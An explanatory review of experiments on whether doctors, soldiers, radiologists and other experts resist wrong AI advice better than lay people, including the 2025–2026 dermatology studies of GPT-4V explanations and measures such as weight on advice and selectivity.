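# Does expertise or education protect people against persuasive but wrong AI arguments?

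## What would it mean for expertise to protect someone from a wrong argument?

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that are trained on text and can converse, explain and argue. Doctors, analysts and patients now consult them for advice, and some of that advice is wrong. Wrong answers tend to sound as confident and orderly as right ones, so readers cannot tell them apart by tone. Many plans for using AI safely in hospitals, armies and AI research therefore rely on an expert to check the system's work and catch its mistakes. Researchers have tested whether experts can do this in experiments on medical diagnosis, aircraft recognition, political persuasion and debates between AIs.

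Suppose a doctor and her patient both look at a photograph of a harmless mole on his back. An AI labels it melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, saying that the border is irregular, the colour is uneven, and one half does not match the other. This case is invented, but *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes a very similar real explanation written by GPT-4V, a 2023 model.

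Doctors do look for all of these signs, so the patient has no basis for doubting the explanation. The doctor can draw on her experience, which may include hundreds of lopsided moles that turned out to be harmless. If she rejects the diagnosis and he believes it, her training looks like the reason, and it may be. But she may instead reject most computer diagnoses, in which case she could also reject a correct diagnosis of a melanoma she had missed. Her response to one wrong explanation isn't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

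### Four things that pass for expertise

Researchers use "expertise" to mean at least four things, and a person can have any of them without the others. Domain expertise is knowledge of the argument's subject, here skin lesions, gained through training and practice. General education is schooling of any sort, which researchers usually record as a person's highest degree. Political knowledge is knowledge of institutions, parties and current issues, which survey researchers measure with short factual quizzes. Knowledge of AI covers how the systems work and where they fail. The patient with the mole might be a history professor who reads three newspapers a day and programs neural networks as a hobby. He would score high on education, political knowledge and knowledge of AI, but he would still be a lay person on the subject of moles.

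There is no reason to expect domain expertise, education, political knowledge and knowledge of AI to give the same protection. Domain expertise lets a reader compare a claim with the facts. Education might make a reader more used to asking for evidence, and political knowledge might provide counterarguments. Someone who knows a lot about AI knows that fluent answers can be wrong. That is a reason to doubt all of them a little, but it does not help much in identifying the wrong ones.

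In practice, the different kinds of expertise occur together. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries on a task of telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The comparison included only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university, so general education was roughly equal. But the cadets knew more about AI. Of the 236 cadets, 33 (14%) answered both questions of an AI quiz correctly, compared with 25 of the 9,000 people in the full public survey. The cadets were also better at the task before receiving any advice, getting 77% correct in practice rounds compared with 52% for the public. If cadets resist wrong advice better, the cause could be military training, knowledge of AI or skill at recognising aircraft, and researchers can only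 try to separate these through statistical adjustment.

Confidence can look like expertise. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who were more confident in their own planning ability relied less on a generative AI's plans. A person can have that confidence whether or not they have the skill to justify it.

### From a bare verdict to a conversation

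The AI in the example gave an explained recommendation, which is a verdict with reasons. It could have given a bare recommendation, just the word "melanoma", perhaps with a percentage. It could have written a one-sided argument that presented all the evidence for cancer and omitted the rest. Or it could have had a dialogue with the doctor, answering her objection that harmless moles are often lopsided.

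If the AI gives only a verdict, the doctor can only compare it with her own. If it also gives reasons, she can test them, and a bad reason can reveal a mistake. But the reasons can also be mistaken for a sign of competence. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes both possibilities and does not predict whether explanations would make people more or less likely to follow wrong advice.

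The evidence on explanations is mostly discouraging. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviewed earlier experiments and found that explanations rarely lead people to agree with an AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown example cases as explanations followed correct advice more often than people shown lists of features, but resisted wrong advice less often than people shown no explanation. Both estimates are imprecise, and the drop in resistance could be anywhere from 1 to about 25%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which readers tended to believe long, plausible prose explanations without looking closely at their accuracy or logic.

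However, many of the "explanations" in this literature are not prose. Schemmer's group, for example, coloured the words in a hotel review that had most influenced a classifier. Coloured words, a written argument and an AI that replies to objections each affect a reader differently, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the others.

### Four outcomes of advice

Advice in any form can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or reject it. Two of the four possible outcomes are mistakes. Automation bias is following automated advice when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is rejecting automated advice when it is right.

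Automation bias can cause errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person does what the machine wrongly suggested. Wrong arguments mostly produce errors of commission, and discussions of AI safety focus on these. But algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is correct, can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

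To score the four outcomes, a researcher has to know what the person thought before seeing the advice. Otherwise a doctor who would have wrongly said "melanoma" anyway would be counted as misled by the AI. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for a first decision, show the advice, and ask again. They count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ, because when the two agree, the researcher can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. Leaving out the cases of agreement loses little in a task with two possible answers. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) reports a pilot with ten students, none of whom changed an answer that the advice had confirmed.

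The rule does not count cases in which the doctor and the AI make the same mistake and the AI then gives her plausible reasons for it. She has neither resisted the AI nor followed it, but the patient still gets the wrong diagnosis. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less, which suggests that an expert is unlikely to catch such mistakes.

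The scoring also requires a right answer, which personal, moral and many political questions may not have. On such questions, researchers can measure how far people's views move, but they cannot say whether those views should have moved.

### How far people move, and whether they move for the right advice

For numerical estimates, the standard measure of movement is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

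Suppose a doctor and a patient each put the chance of cancer at 20%, and the AI says 80%. If the doctor ends at 35%, she has moved 15 of the 60 points between her first estimate and the advice, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.25. If the patient ends at 65%, his weight is 0.75. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it fully. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) used this measure to compare advice labelled as human with advice labelled as AI. When the first estimate is already close to the advice, a small change in the final estimate changes the weight a lot, so researchers trim the weights. In one of its summaries, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) drops rounds where the gap is less than five units and limits the remaining weights to the range from 0 to 1.

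Weight on advice doesn't measure whether the advice was right. The doctor's weight of 0.25 was good judgement because the mole was harmless, but it would have been bad judgement if the mole had been a melanoma. To know how well she is protected, we need to know whether she gives more weight to good advice than to bad. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites experiments with numerical estimates in which people moved almost 50% of the way towards excellent advice, about 30% towards average advice and still about 10% towards persistently bad advice. Those people were distinguishing good advisers from bad ones, partly by track record. An LLM can be right about one mole and wrong about the next, with the same track record both times, so the doctor has to judge the argument itself.

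For yes-or-no questions, the matching measure is selectivity, which is the rate at which a person switches to the AI's answer when it is right minus the rate when it is wrong, among cases where the two initially disagree. A selectivity of zero means the person switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong.

An invented example shows why the difference is needed. Three reviewers each face 100 two-answer cases on which they and the AI disagree. The AI is right in 70 cases and the reviewer is right in the other 30. A reviewer's final score is the number of right AI answers they accept plus the number of wrong ones they refuse. Reviewer A accepts 56 of the 70 right answers and refuses 15 of the 30 wrong ones, for a score of 71.

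| Reviewer | Switches to right advice | Switches to wrong advice | Selectivity | Wrong answers followed | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 15 | 71 |
| B | 40% | 25% | 15 points | 7.5 | 50.5 |
| C | 80% | 25% | 55 points | 7.5 | 78.5 |

Reviewer B follows half as many wrong answers as A but gets over 20 fewer cases right, because B also follows half as much of the right advice. This pattern is indiscriminate discounting. Someone who copied the AI every time would have gotten 70 cases right, one fewer than A and many more than B. Only C shows selective resistance, rejecting wrong advice while still accepting right advice.

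A study that reported only how many wrong answers people followed would rate B and C as equal. A study that reported how often they switched at all would rate B the most resistant of the three. That measure is common, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the switch fraction. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the general point with an AI that is right two times in three. People who follow it two times in three can end up anywhere from 33.3% to 100% correct, depending on which recommendations they follow.

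B's caution would still beat A's approach if the AI were right in fewer than about 38 of the 100 disagreements, and how often the AI is right in a disagreement depends on the person's expertise. Suppose an AI answers 80% of all two-answer cases correctly and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the people it advises. A lay person who is right 60% of the time disagrees with it on 44 cases in 100, and the AI is right in 32 of those, or 73%. An expert who is right 90% of the time disagrees with it on 26, and the AI is right in only 8, or 31%. The lay person would do better to defer and the expert to hold firm, even if neither has any idea which particular answers are wrong. Real cases are less tidy, because people and AIs tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Still, an expert may follow wrong advice less often than a lay person just because the expert has less need of advice.

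Real results can look like B's. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier much older than LLMs. Those who saw only its recommendations kept a right first answer against wrong advice 72% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that people could tell when the AI was wrong. But the same people switched to right advice only 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, a selectivity of about 1.5 points. They mostly kept their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong. When the words that influenced the classifier were highlighted in colour, selectivity rose to about 8 points (38.9% against 30.6%), which is still small. Participants had little knowledge with which to judge the advice, since they scored about 55%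 unaided on a task where guessing scores 50%.

Changing the form of advice can also push people towards B or towards A without making them any more like C. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate made people less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to neglect right advice, however accurate the AI was. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found the opposite effect among 240 people who judged used-car prices. When the display showed that the AI's readings of the photographs and of the specifications agreed, people followed its overall advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the readings agreed.

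### What a fair test needs

A fair test gives experts and lay people the same task. If doctors name rare skin diseases while patients choose between two answers, the difference in tasks could explain any difference in how they respond to a wrong AI. Such comparisons are uncommon. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI at the right times. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, and 45% set tasks unrelated to what the participants knew. Kahn and colleagues gave the public and the cadets the same task, but surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI advice familiar to many people.

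The test also has to include both right and wrong advice, because B and C in the example would look the same if all the advice were wrong, and A and C would look the same if all of it were right.

Researchers also need a baseline of what people do without AI. A human-first design, in which people answer before they see the AI's answer, supplies one for every case, unlike an AI-first design, in which they see the AI's answer before giving their own. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues for recording the person's own prediction, because researchers can then compare the person and AI together with the person alone, the AI alone and the best possible combination of the two. But the human-first design is less realistic, because many people read the AI's answer first, and committing to an answer may make a person cling to it. A separate group without AI helps,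 provided its members can also revise their answers, since a second look alone will change some answers. Respondents could not revise their answers in the trials without advice that Kahn's team ran.

Finally, people must be right often enough without the AI for wrong advice to lower their accuracy measurably. Someone who gets 10 cases in 100 right can lose at most those 10, so finding no loss may only mean that there was almost nothing to lose. In the dermatology study, the family doctors, who had a harder task than the lay people, put the right disease first just 11.5% of the time unaided. Very skilled experts leave the AI few mistakes to correct. The expert who was right 90% of the time gave the AI only 8 chances in 100 to correct her, and a researcher needs many more than 8 to estimate how often she rejects right advice.

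## Do experts resist wrong AI advice, or all AI advice?

Several experiments suggest that experts resist advice in general, including good advice. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) compared 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors, with 301 lay people from Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The professionals made forecasts at work more often, averaging 3.7 on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), compared with 2.3 for the lay people.

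Everyone guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and estimated the probability of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, the EU or a country in the EU or North America imposing sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of that year, and the United Kingdom formally beginning to leave the EU before July 2017. All of them then saw the same advice, which was an average of other people's estimates, and could revise their answers. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

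The professionals gave the advice less weight than the lay people did, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Lay people gave more weight to the same number when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The professionals discounted it heavily whichever source they were told it came from, and moved their estimates toward it by less than the 30% or so that is usual in experiments on advice. The main analysis pooled all four questions, including two (the stranger's weight and Tesla's deliveries) that the researchers had chosen because they were outside the professionals' field. So the overall result doesn't show that the professionals discounted advice because they knew more about the subject.

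Logg and colleagues also conclude that the discounting made the professionals less accurate. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, a measure of error that runs from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no event it comes to

Brier score = 2 × (forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. When the advice carried the human label, the professionals and the lay people were about equally accurate. When it carried the algorithm label, the lay people did better.

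This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the advice was not very good. The advice on Tesla was 20%, and Tesla fell just short of 80,000 cars, so it scored 0.08 (lower is better). The advice on Brexit was 54%, which scored 0.42, hardly better than the 0.5 for answering 50%. The advice on sanctions was 12%, and the event happened on 29 December 2016, so it scored 1.55. Someone who copied all three would have averaged 0.68, worse than answering 50% each time. Discounting the advice probably hurt the professionals' accuracy most on the question about cars. On the sanctions question, which was in their field, discounting should have helped anyone whose own forecast was above 12%. Three forecasts are too few to show whether the professionals could tell good advice from bad.

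### Good advice that experts left unused

A trial with an actual LLM gives stronger evidence that experts fail to use good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors in late 2023 to work through written cases with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model but much weaker than those of 2026. Both groups could also use their normal reference sources. Expert raters who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis.

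The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and the doctors without it 74%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports an adjusted difference of 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors who used it might have done much better by just submitting its answers. They don't seem to have spent extra time checking its answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that they averaged 519 seconds per case, against 565 for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

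The trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little, so we can't conclude that the cause was algorithm aversion. Goh and colleagues suggest that some may have written poor prompts, some may have stuck to their first idea, and some may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. A doctor who never saw the right answer because of a poor prompt did not reject it. And because GPT-4 was so often right on these cases, the trial provides little evidence of how the doctors would have handled a wrong answer. Testing that requires trials that deliberately supply wrong answers.

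Soldiers show a similar reluctance. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they were averse to its recommendations, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. They were less averse when the system explained itself. But a soldier may refuse a strike because it would kill too many civilians, even if the system has identified the target correctly, so we can't tell from a refusal whether the soldier can spot a wrong identification.

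It is also unclear how well this reluctance carries over to war. The paper discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed targets in Gaza. By some reports, its operators trusted it enough to approve suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, though Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. If the reports were right, people who were wary in an experiment may have been much less wary at work.

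### Distrusting AI without catching its mistakes

An experiment with chest X-rays shows that experts can distrust AI and still follow it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients. The second group often looks at chest X-rays but has less training in reading them. For each patient, the doctors saw the X-ray, a short description of the patient and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were right and two were wrong. Human experts had produced all of them, but the researchers told some doctors that they came from an AI and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

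The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI, while the other doctors showed no clear difference. The radiologists lowered their ratings by a similar amount whether the advice was right or wrong, so they were reacting to the AI label rather than to errors in the advice. The label had no clear effect on their diagnoses, and wrong advice misled them about as often when it was labeled as coming from an AI as when it was labeled as coming from a colleague.

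Each doctor received wrong advice twice, and both groups often made the wrong diagnosis when this happened. Of the radiologists, 27.5% were wrong both times and 28.3% were right both times. Among the other doctors, 41.7% were wrong both times and 17.3% were right both times. The rest got one of the two right, so radiologists were correct about 50% of the time and the other doctors about 38%. Expertise in reading X-rays therefore helped, but radiologists were still wrong about half the time. Some doctors would have missed the diagnosis without any advice, and the experiment had no unaided group to show how many.

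The radiologists partly noticed which advice was wrong. They rated it one point lower than right advice, while the other doctors rated it only 0.4 points lower. Doctors in both groups were also less confident in the diagnoses they got wrong, so they often had some sense that the advice was wrong but followed it anyway. That sense must have come from the X-ray or the patient's description, because the AI label was equally common on right and wrong advice. A radiologist who believes that AI is unreliable has a reason to check every suggestion, but still has to find something in the X-ray that contradicts the wrong ones.

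Radiologists have the most trouble spotting wrong advice where they most need help. Wrong advice made an especially large difference in two cases where the disease was in places that readers of X-rays often overlook, behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs. More experienced radiologists made more accurate diagnoses overall, but nothing the researchers measured, including years of experience, reliably predicted who would fall for wrong advice.

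### Were the West Point cadets selective?

The best evidence here that a trained group can resist wrong advice selectively comes from Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment, which compared West Point cadets with young members of the public. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its partly hidden wings and tail. They then read a sentence saying that an AI algorithm or a human analyst had identified it as friendly or hostile, and could change their answer. The sentence gave no reasons, and no real AI was involved.

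In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. By the researchers' count, the cadets rejected right advice about as often as the public did (44.4% of trials against 45.1%), so their extra resistance seems to have been specific to wrong advice.

However, these percentages are shares of all the trials counted, including those where the mistake was impossible. For example, nobody could follow wrong advice when the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for practice accuracy, AI background, views of AI, age and sex. They estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, so the gap remained.

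The figures for right advice are more doubtful. The paper describes the trials as ones in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. With two possible answers and advice that is right half the time, the AI should contradict the person in about half of the rounds with advice. Each member of the public played five easier rounds, and four of the nine kinds of round had AI advice, so about 1,560 rounds should have had advice, and the AI should have contradicted the person in about 780 of them. The paper counts 1,592 trials, so it seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the person. Many of those who "rejected" right advice had therefore probably given the right answer already and had no reason to change it.

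If so, the cadets did better than the public despite the equal percentages. Cadets were better at the task, so more of their unchanged answers would have been right from the start. For a rough calculation, suppose that half the advice was right and that first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, 77% for the cadets and 52% for the public. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the cadets would then have switched to the right answer in 29 of about 59 cases, and the public in 78 of about 382.

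| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all trials (reported) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of trials with wrong advice (reported, adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Switched to wrong advice after a right first answer (rough estimate) | 35% | 10% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer (rough estimate) | 20% | 49% |

The estimates in the last two rows are uncertain. A dozen more or fewer trials with right advice would move the cadets' 49% by about 20 points, and time pressure probably made everyone's first answers worse than in practice. But if the advice was evenly split between right and wrong, the cadets would still count as selective unless fewer than 41% of their first answers were right, which would be worse than guessing. So the cadets probably didn't just ignore advice, even though they changed their answers less often than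 the public overall (after 14% of recommendations, against 23%).

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the AI or analyst had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The young members of the public made almost no distinction. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, but it can't have helped the cadets in this experiment, because the researchers had randomised which advice was right.

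The reason the cadets differed is less clear. The study compared cadets, who had chosen a military academy and been accepted by it, with members of the public. It did not train anyone, although Defense One (2026) reported that West Point cadets "can be trained" to be more appropriately sceptical of AI. In the regression, neither skill in the practice rounds nor AI background predicted who followed wrong advice. As with the radiologists, scepticism about AI did not predict this either, although the cadets were more likely than the public to doubt that AI is more accurate than humans.

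The public was surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, which could also explain part of the result. By 2025 most people had much more experience of AI being wrong, and that may well affect how willing they are to change an answer on an AI's advice. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of people's first answers, but it may not be true of their willingness to change them.

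### Does knowing about AI help?

Kahn and colleagues suspect that knowledge of AI is part of the explanation, partly because of an earlier study by two of them, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Horowitz and Kahn ran the aircraft task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to use it about as much as they should. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index of AI background.

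As predicted, the share of answers people changed after AI advice rose from 20% at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the top. When people were ranked only by familiarity, meaning how much they had heard or read about AI, the share rose more steeply, from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%.

But the curve shows how often people switched, whether the advice was right or wrong. The fall from 25% to 16% could mean that people who know more about AI catch more of its mistakes, or that they ignore more of its advice in general. Logg and colleagues' findings are closer to the second explanation. People who were more certain that they knew what an algorithm was gave less weight to advice, including advice from humans. Also, hardly anyone got full marks on the AI quiz, so the curve is based on few people at the highest scores.

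After adjustment for other characteristics, each step up a six-level education scale was associated with about 0.7 points more switching after AI advice, while each additional right answer in the five practice rounds was associated with about 1.1 points less. Both effects are small, but they suggest that being good at the task, unlike general education, makes people more likely to keep their own answers.

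### When holding firm pays off

Discounting all advice can be sensible or a mistake, depending on how good the adviser is compared with the expert. In the aircraft experiment, the advice was right only about half the time. A cadet who could identify 77% of the aircraft alone would have done well to ignore it, although nobody had told the cadets so. GPT-4 was a much better adviser to the doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues, and doctors who ignored it missed a lot of useful advice. As AI systems improve, experts lose more by habitually discounting AI advice, but they still need to catch the remaining mistakes.

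The timing of the advice may also explain why some experts kept their own answers and others followed the AI. The national security professionals and the cadets answered before they saw any advice, and mostly kept their answers. The radiologists saw the suggested diagnosis together with the X-ray, and many accepted it. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors normally ask a colleague for advice after looking at a case themselves. If the advice is there from the start, they may look for signs that confirm it instead of making a full assessment. None of these experiments varied the order, and they differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, much of what looks like expert resistance to AI may be reluctance to change an answer already given, whether that answer was right or wrong.

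It would also not help when the AI fails to raise an alarm. These experiments all tested errors of commission. For errors of omission, experience may even be a disadvantage. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more likely to make such errors than inexperienced ones.

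## Do fluent AI explanations mislead doctors less than lay people?

In the aircraft experiment, participants read a verdict without reasons. Xu and colleagues tested how doctors and lay people respond when an LLM supplies the reasons, in dermatology experiments published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The main figures reported from the published version match those in the December 2025 preprint, which has fuller statistics.

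In an MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe summarizes the result as non-experts deferring to wrong advice and clinicians catching the errors. The evidence that non-experts defer is fairly good, but the evidence that clinicians catch the errors is much weaker.

### The tasks and the explanations

The 623 lay people first completed a short tutorial on the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma covering asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution (change over time). They then each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two.

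The 153 primary care physicians, who averaged six years of practice, got a harder task. For each of 12 photographs, they typed up to three possible diagnoses, using an autocomplete list of 445 skin diseases. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. The AI was correct on an average of 9.5 of the 12. The researchers also gave this task to 320 medical students to compare people with more and less training on the same cases.

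Each participant saw the AI's predictions in one of four forms. Some saw only the predicted disease and the AI's confidence in it. Others also saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the prediction, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V.

Separate image classifiers made the diagnoses, and the researchers asked GPT-4V to explain the reasons for each one in a few bullet points. The prompt told it to list only criteria it was certain of and to say nothing else. So when a classifier was wrong, GPT-4V argued for the wrong diagnosis, and the prompt gave it no way to disagree. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt may have made the explanations sound more confident.

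About half of each group worked human-first. The other half worked AI-first, and then reconsidered their answers with the AI's output hidden.

### LLM explanations made lay people follow the AI more

Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each form of advice. The physicians' figures are for their first-listed diagnosis, after statistical adjustment.

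| Form of advice | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, all cases | Physicians, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

LLM explanations helped lay people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Wrong advice did 6.5 points more harm with an LLM explanation than as a bare prediction, though that difference alone could be due to chance. But the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was about 11 points wider with LLM explanations (95% confidence interval 1 to 22 points), which is reasonable evidence that the explanations made people follow the AI more.

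The fall of 21.1 points looks much worse than the rise of 13.4, partly because lay people had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. If about 70% of their first answers were right, whether the AI was right or wrong, then with LLM explanations they would have corrected about 44% of their mistakes when the AI was right and given up about 30% of their right answers when it was wrong. With bare predictions, the figures would have been about 28% and 21%. So lay people may have had some ability to tell good advice from bad, though probably less than this calculation implies, since photographs that an AI gets wrong are likely to be harder for people too.

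In this experiment the explanations did more good than harm overall, because the AI was right 83% of the time. If the effects stayed the same size, LLM explanations would produce more right answers than predictions alone as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. That calculation treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, though a missed melanoma is worse for the patient. Nearly all of the lay people's improvement came from recognising harmless moles, and their accuracy on melanomas barely changed.

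Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was, but this quality didn't seem to matter much. Among low-rated explanations of correct predictions, GPT-4V's text raised lay accuracy by about 11 points more than the heatmaps and about 9 points more than the similar photographs. When the AI was wrong, the LLM explanations also made lay people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right.

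### Physicians' accuracy held steady

Wrong advice, whatever its form, changed the physicians' accuracy by at most about 2 points. They also gained least from LLM explanations, although the difference between 17.7 and 25.8 points could easily be due to chance (Digital Health Insights, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?*, 2026).

The explanations did help the physicians judge how sure to be. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with LLM explanations, and the improvement held even when the AI was wrong.

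The medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they answered correctly only when the AI was right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. It was also 7.3 points lower among people who said they knew more about skin disease.

### Why the same reasons could persuade a patient and not a doctor

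The researchers think these results arose because doctors and lay people use an explanation for different purposes. A doctor already has a diagnosis in mind and tests the explanation against what she knows. A lay person has little to test it against, so "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence", Xu says in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Biomedical Informatics at Columbia University.

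The harmless mole that the AI called melanoma shows how this could work. The mole in the study's similar case was a dysplastic nevus, a benign mole that looks irregular. The researchers found that GPT-4V's explanations rarely invented features, but often relied on ones that were only partly present or hard to see. A lay person who checked whether one half of the mole differed from the other might well have agreed that it did.

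The lay person doesn't know how often harmless moles look like that. Suppose that 80% of melanomas are asymmetric, and that the doctor knows from experience that 40% of harmless moles are too (these figures are invented). Asymmetry is then twice as likely in a melanoma as in a harmless mole. If she starts with a 20% estimate of the chance of cancer, learning that the mole is asymmetric should raise it to 33%. The patient also starts at 20%, but he assumes that only 10% of harmless moles are asymmetric. He therefore thinks asymmetry is eight times as likely in a melanoma, and his estimate rises to 67%.

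Both have reasoned correctly from what they believe. The patient could be highly educated, good at probability and careful to check every claim against the photograph, and would still end up at 67%. A bullet point saying that the mole is asymmetric doesn't give him the one fact he needs, which is how common asymmetry is in harmless moles.

The tutorial may have made this worse. It taught lay people the ABCDE rule, and GPT-4V had instructions to follow the same rule, so they could recognise its reasons as the kind a doctor would give. But they hadn't seen enough moles to know how little those reasons can prove. The experiment had no group without the tutorial, so we can't tell whether it made people easier to mislead.

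Another reason to give the written explanation little weight is that GPT-4V received the diagnosis and wrote reasons for it. Readers would get reasons for melanoma whenever the classifier predicted melanoma, rightly or wrongly, so the existence of an explanation was no evidence that the diagnosis was right. Readers could only tell by checking whether the reasons fit the photograph, which takes experience.

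The account is plausible, and the closer match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy supports it. But the researchers recorded only diagnoses and confidence ratings, not how anyone reasoned. The experiments also may not have shown the difference between doctors and lay people that the account is meant to explain.

### The physicians had almost nothing to lose

Wrong LLM explanations lowered lay people's accuracy by 21.1 percentage points, from a starting level near 70%. The physicians' accuracy could not have fallen that far, because they ranked the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases without the AI.

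The physicians' result rests on very few cases. Only those who worked human-first, about half of the 153, gave an answer without AI. With about 2.5 wrong predictions each, they faced roughly 190 cases. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have started with about 22 right answers, or five or six for each form of advice. If they had abandoned 30% of those, as lay people did by the estimate above, their accuracy would have dropped by about 3.5 points. An experiment with so few initially right answers can't distinguish a drop of that size from no drop.

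Lay people might have looked just as resilient on a task like the physicians'. Lutton (2026) reports on a trial in which people tried to name skin conditions from photographs. They were right 22.8% of the time with an AI tool and 7.9% with web searches. Like the physicians, they did so poorly without AI that wrong advice could hardly have lowered their accuracy.

Measuring accuracy also misses cases where a physician switches from one wrong answer to another. Suppose she first writes "ringworm" for a rash that is really Lyme disease, then changes her answer to eczema after seeing the AI's explanation for it. The explanation has persuaded her of something false, but both her answers were wrong, so her accuracy hasn't changed. This could have happened often, because there were hundreds of diseases to choose from and the physicians' first answers were usually wrong. It couldn't happen in the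 lay task, which had only two possible answers.

The physicians also seem to have left a lot of good advice unused. The AI was right in about 80% of their cases, but with its help they put the right disease first only about 33% of the time and included it among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time. Some of their apparent resistance to wrong advice may therefore have come from discounting advice whether it was right or wrong, as other experts did, or from a habit of listing the AI's suggestion second or third.

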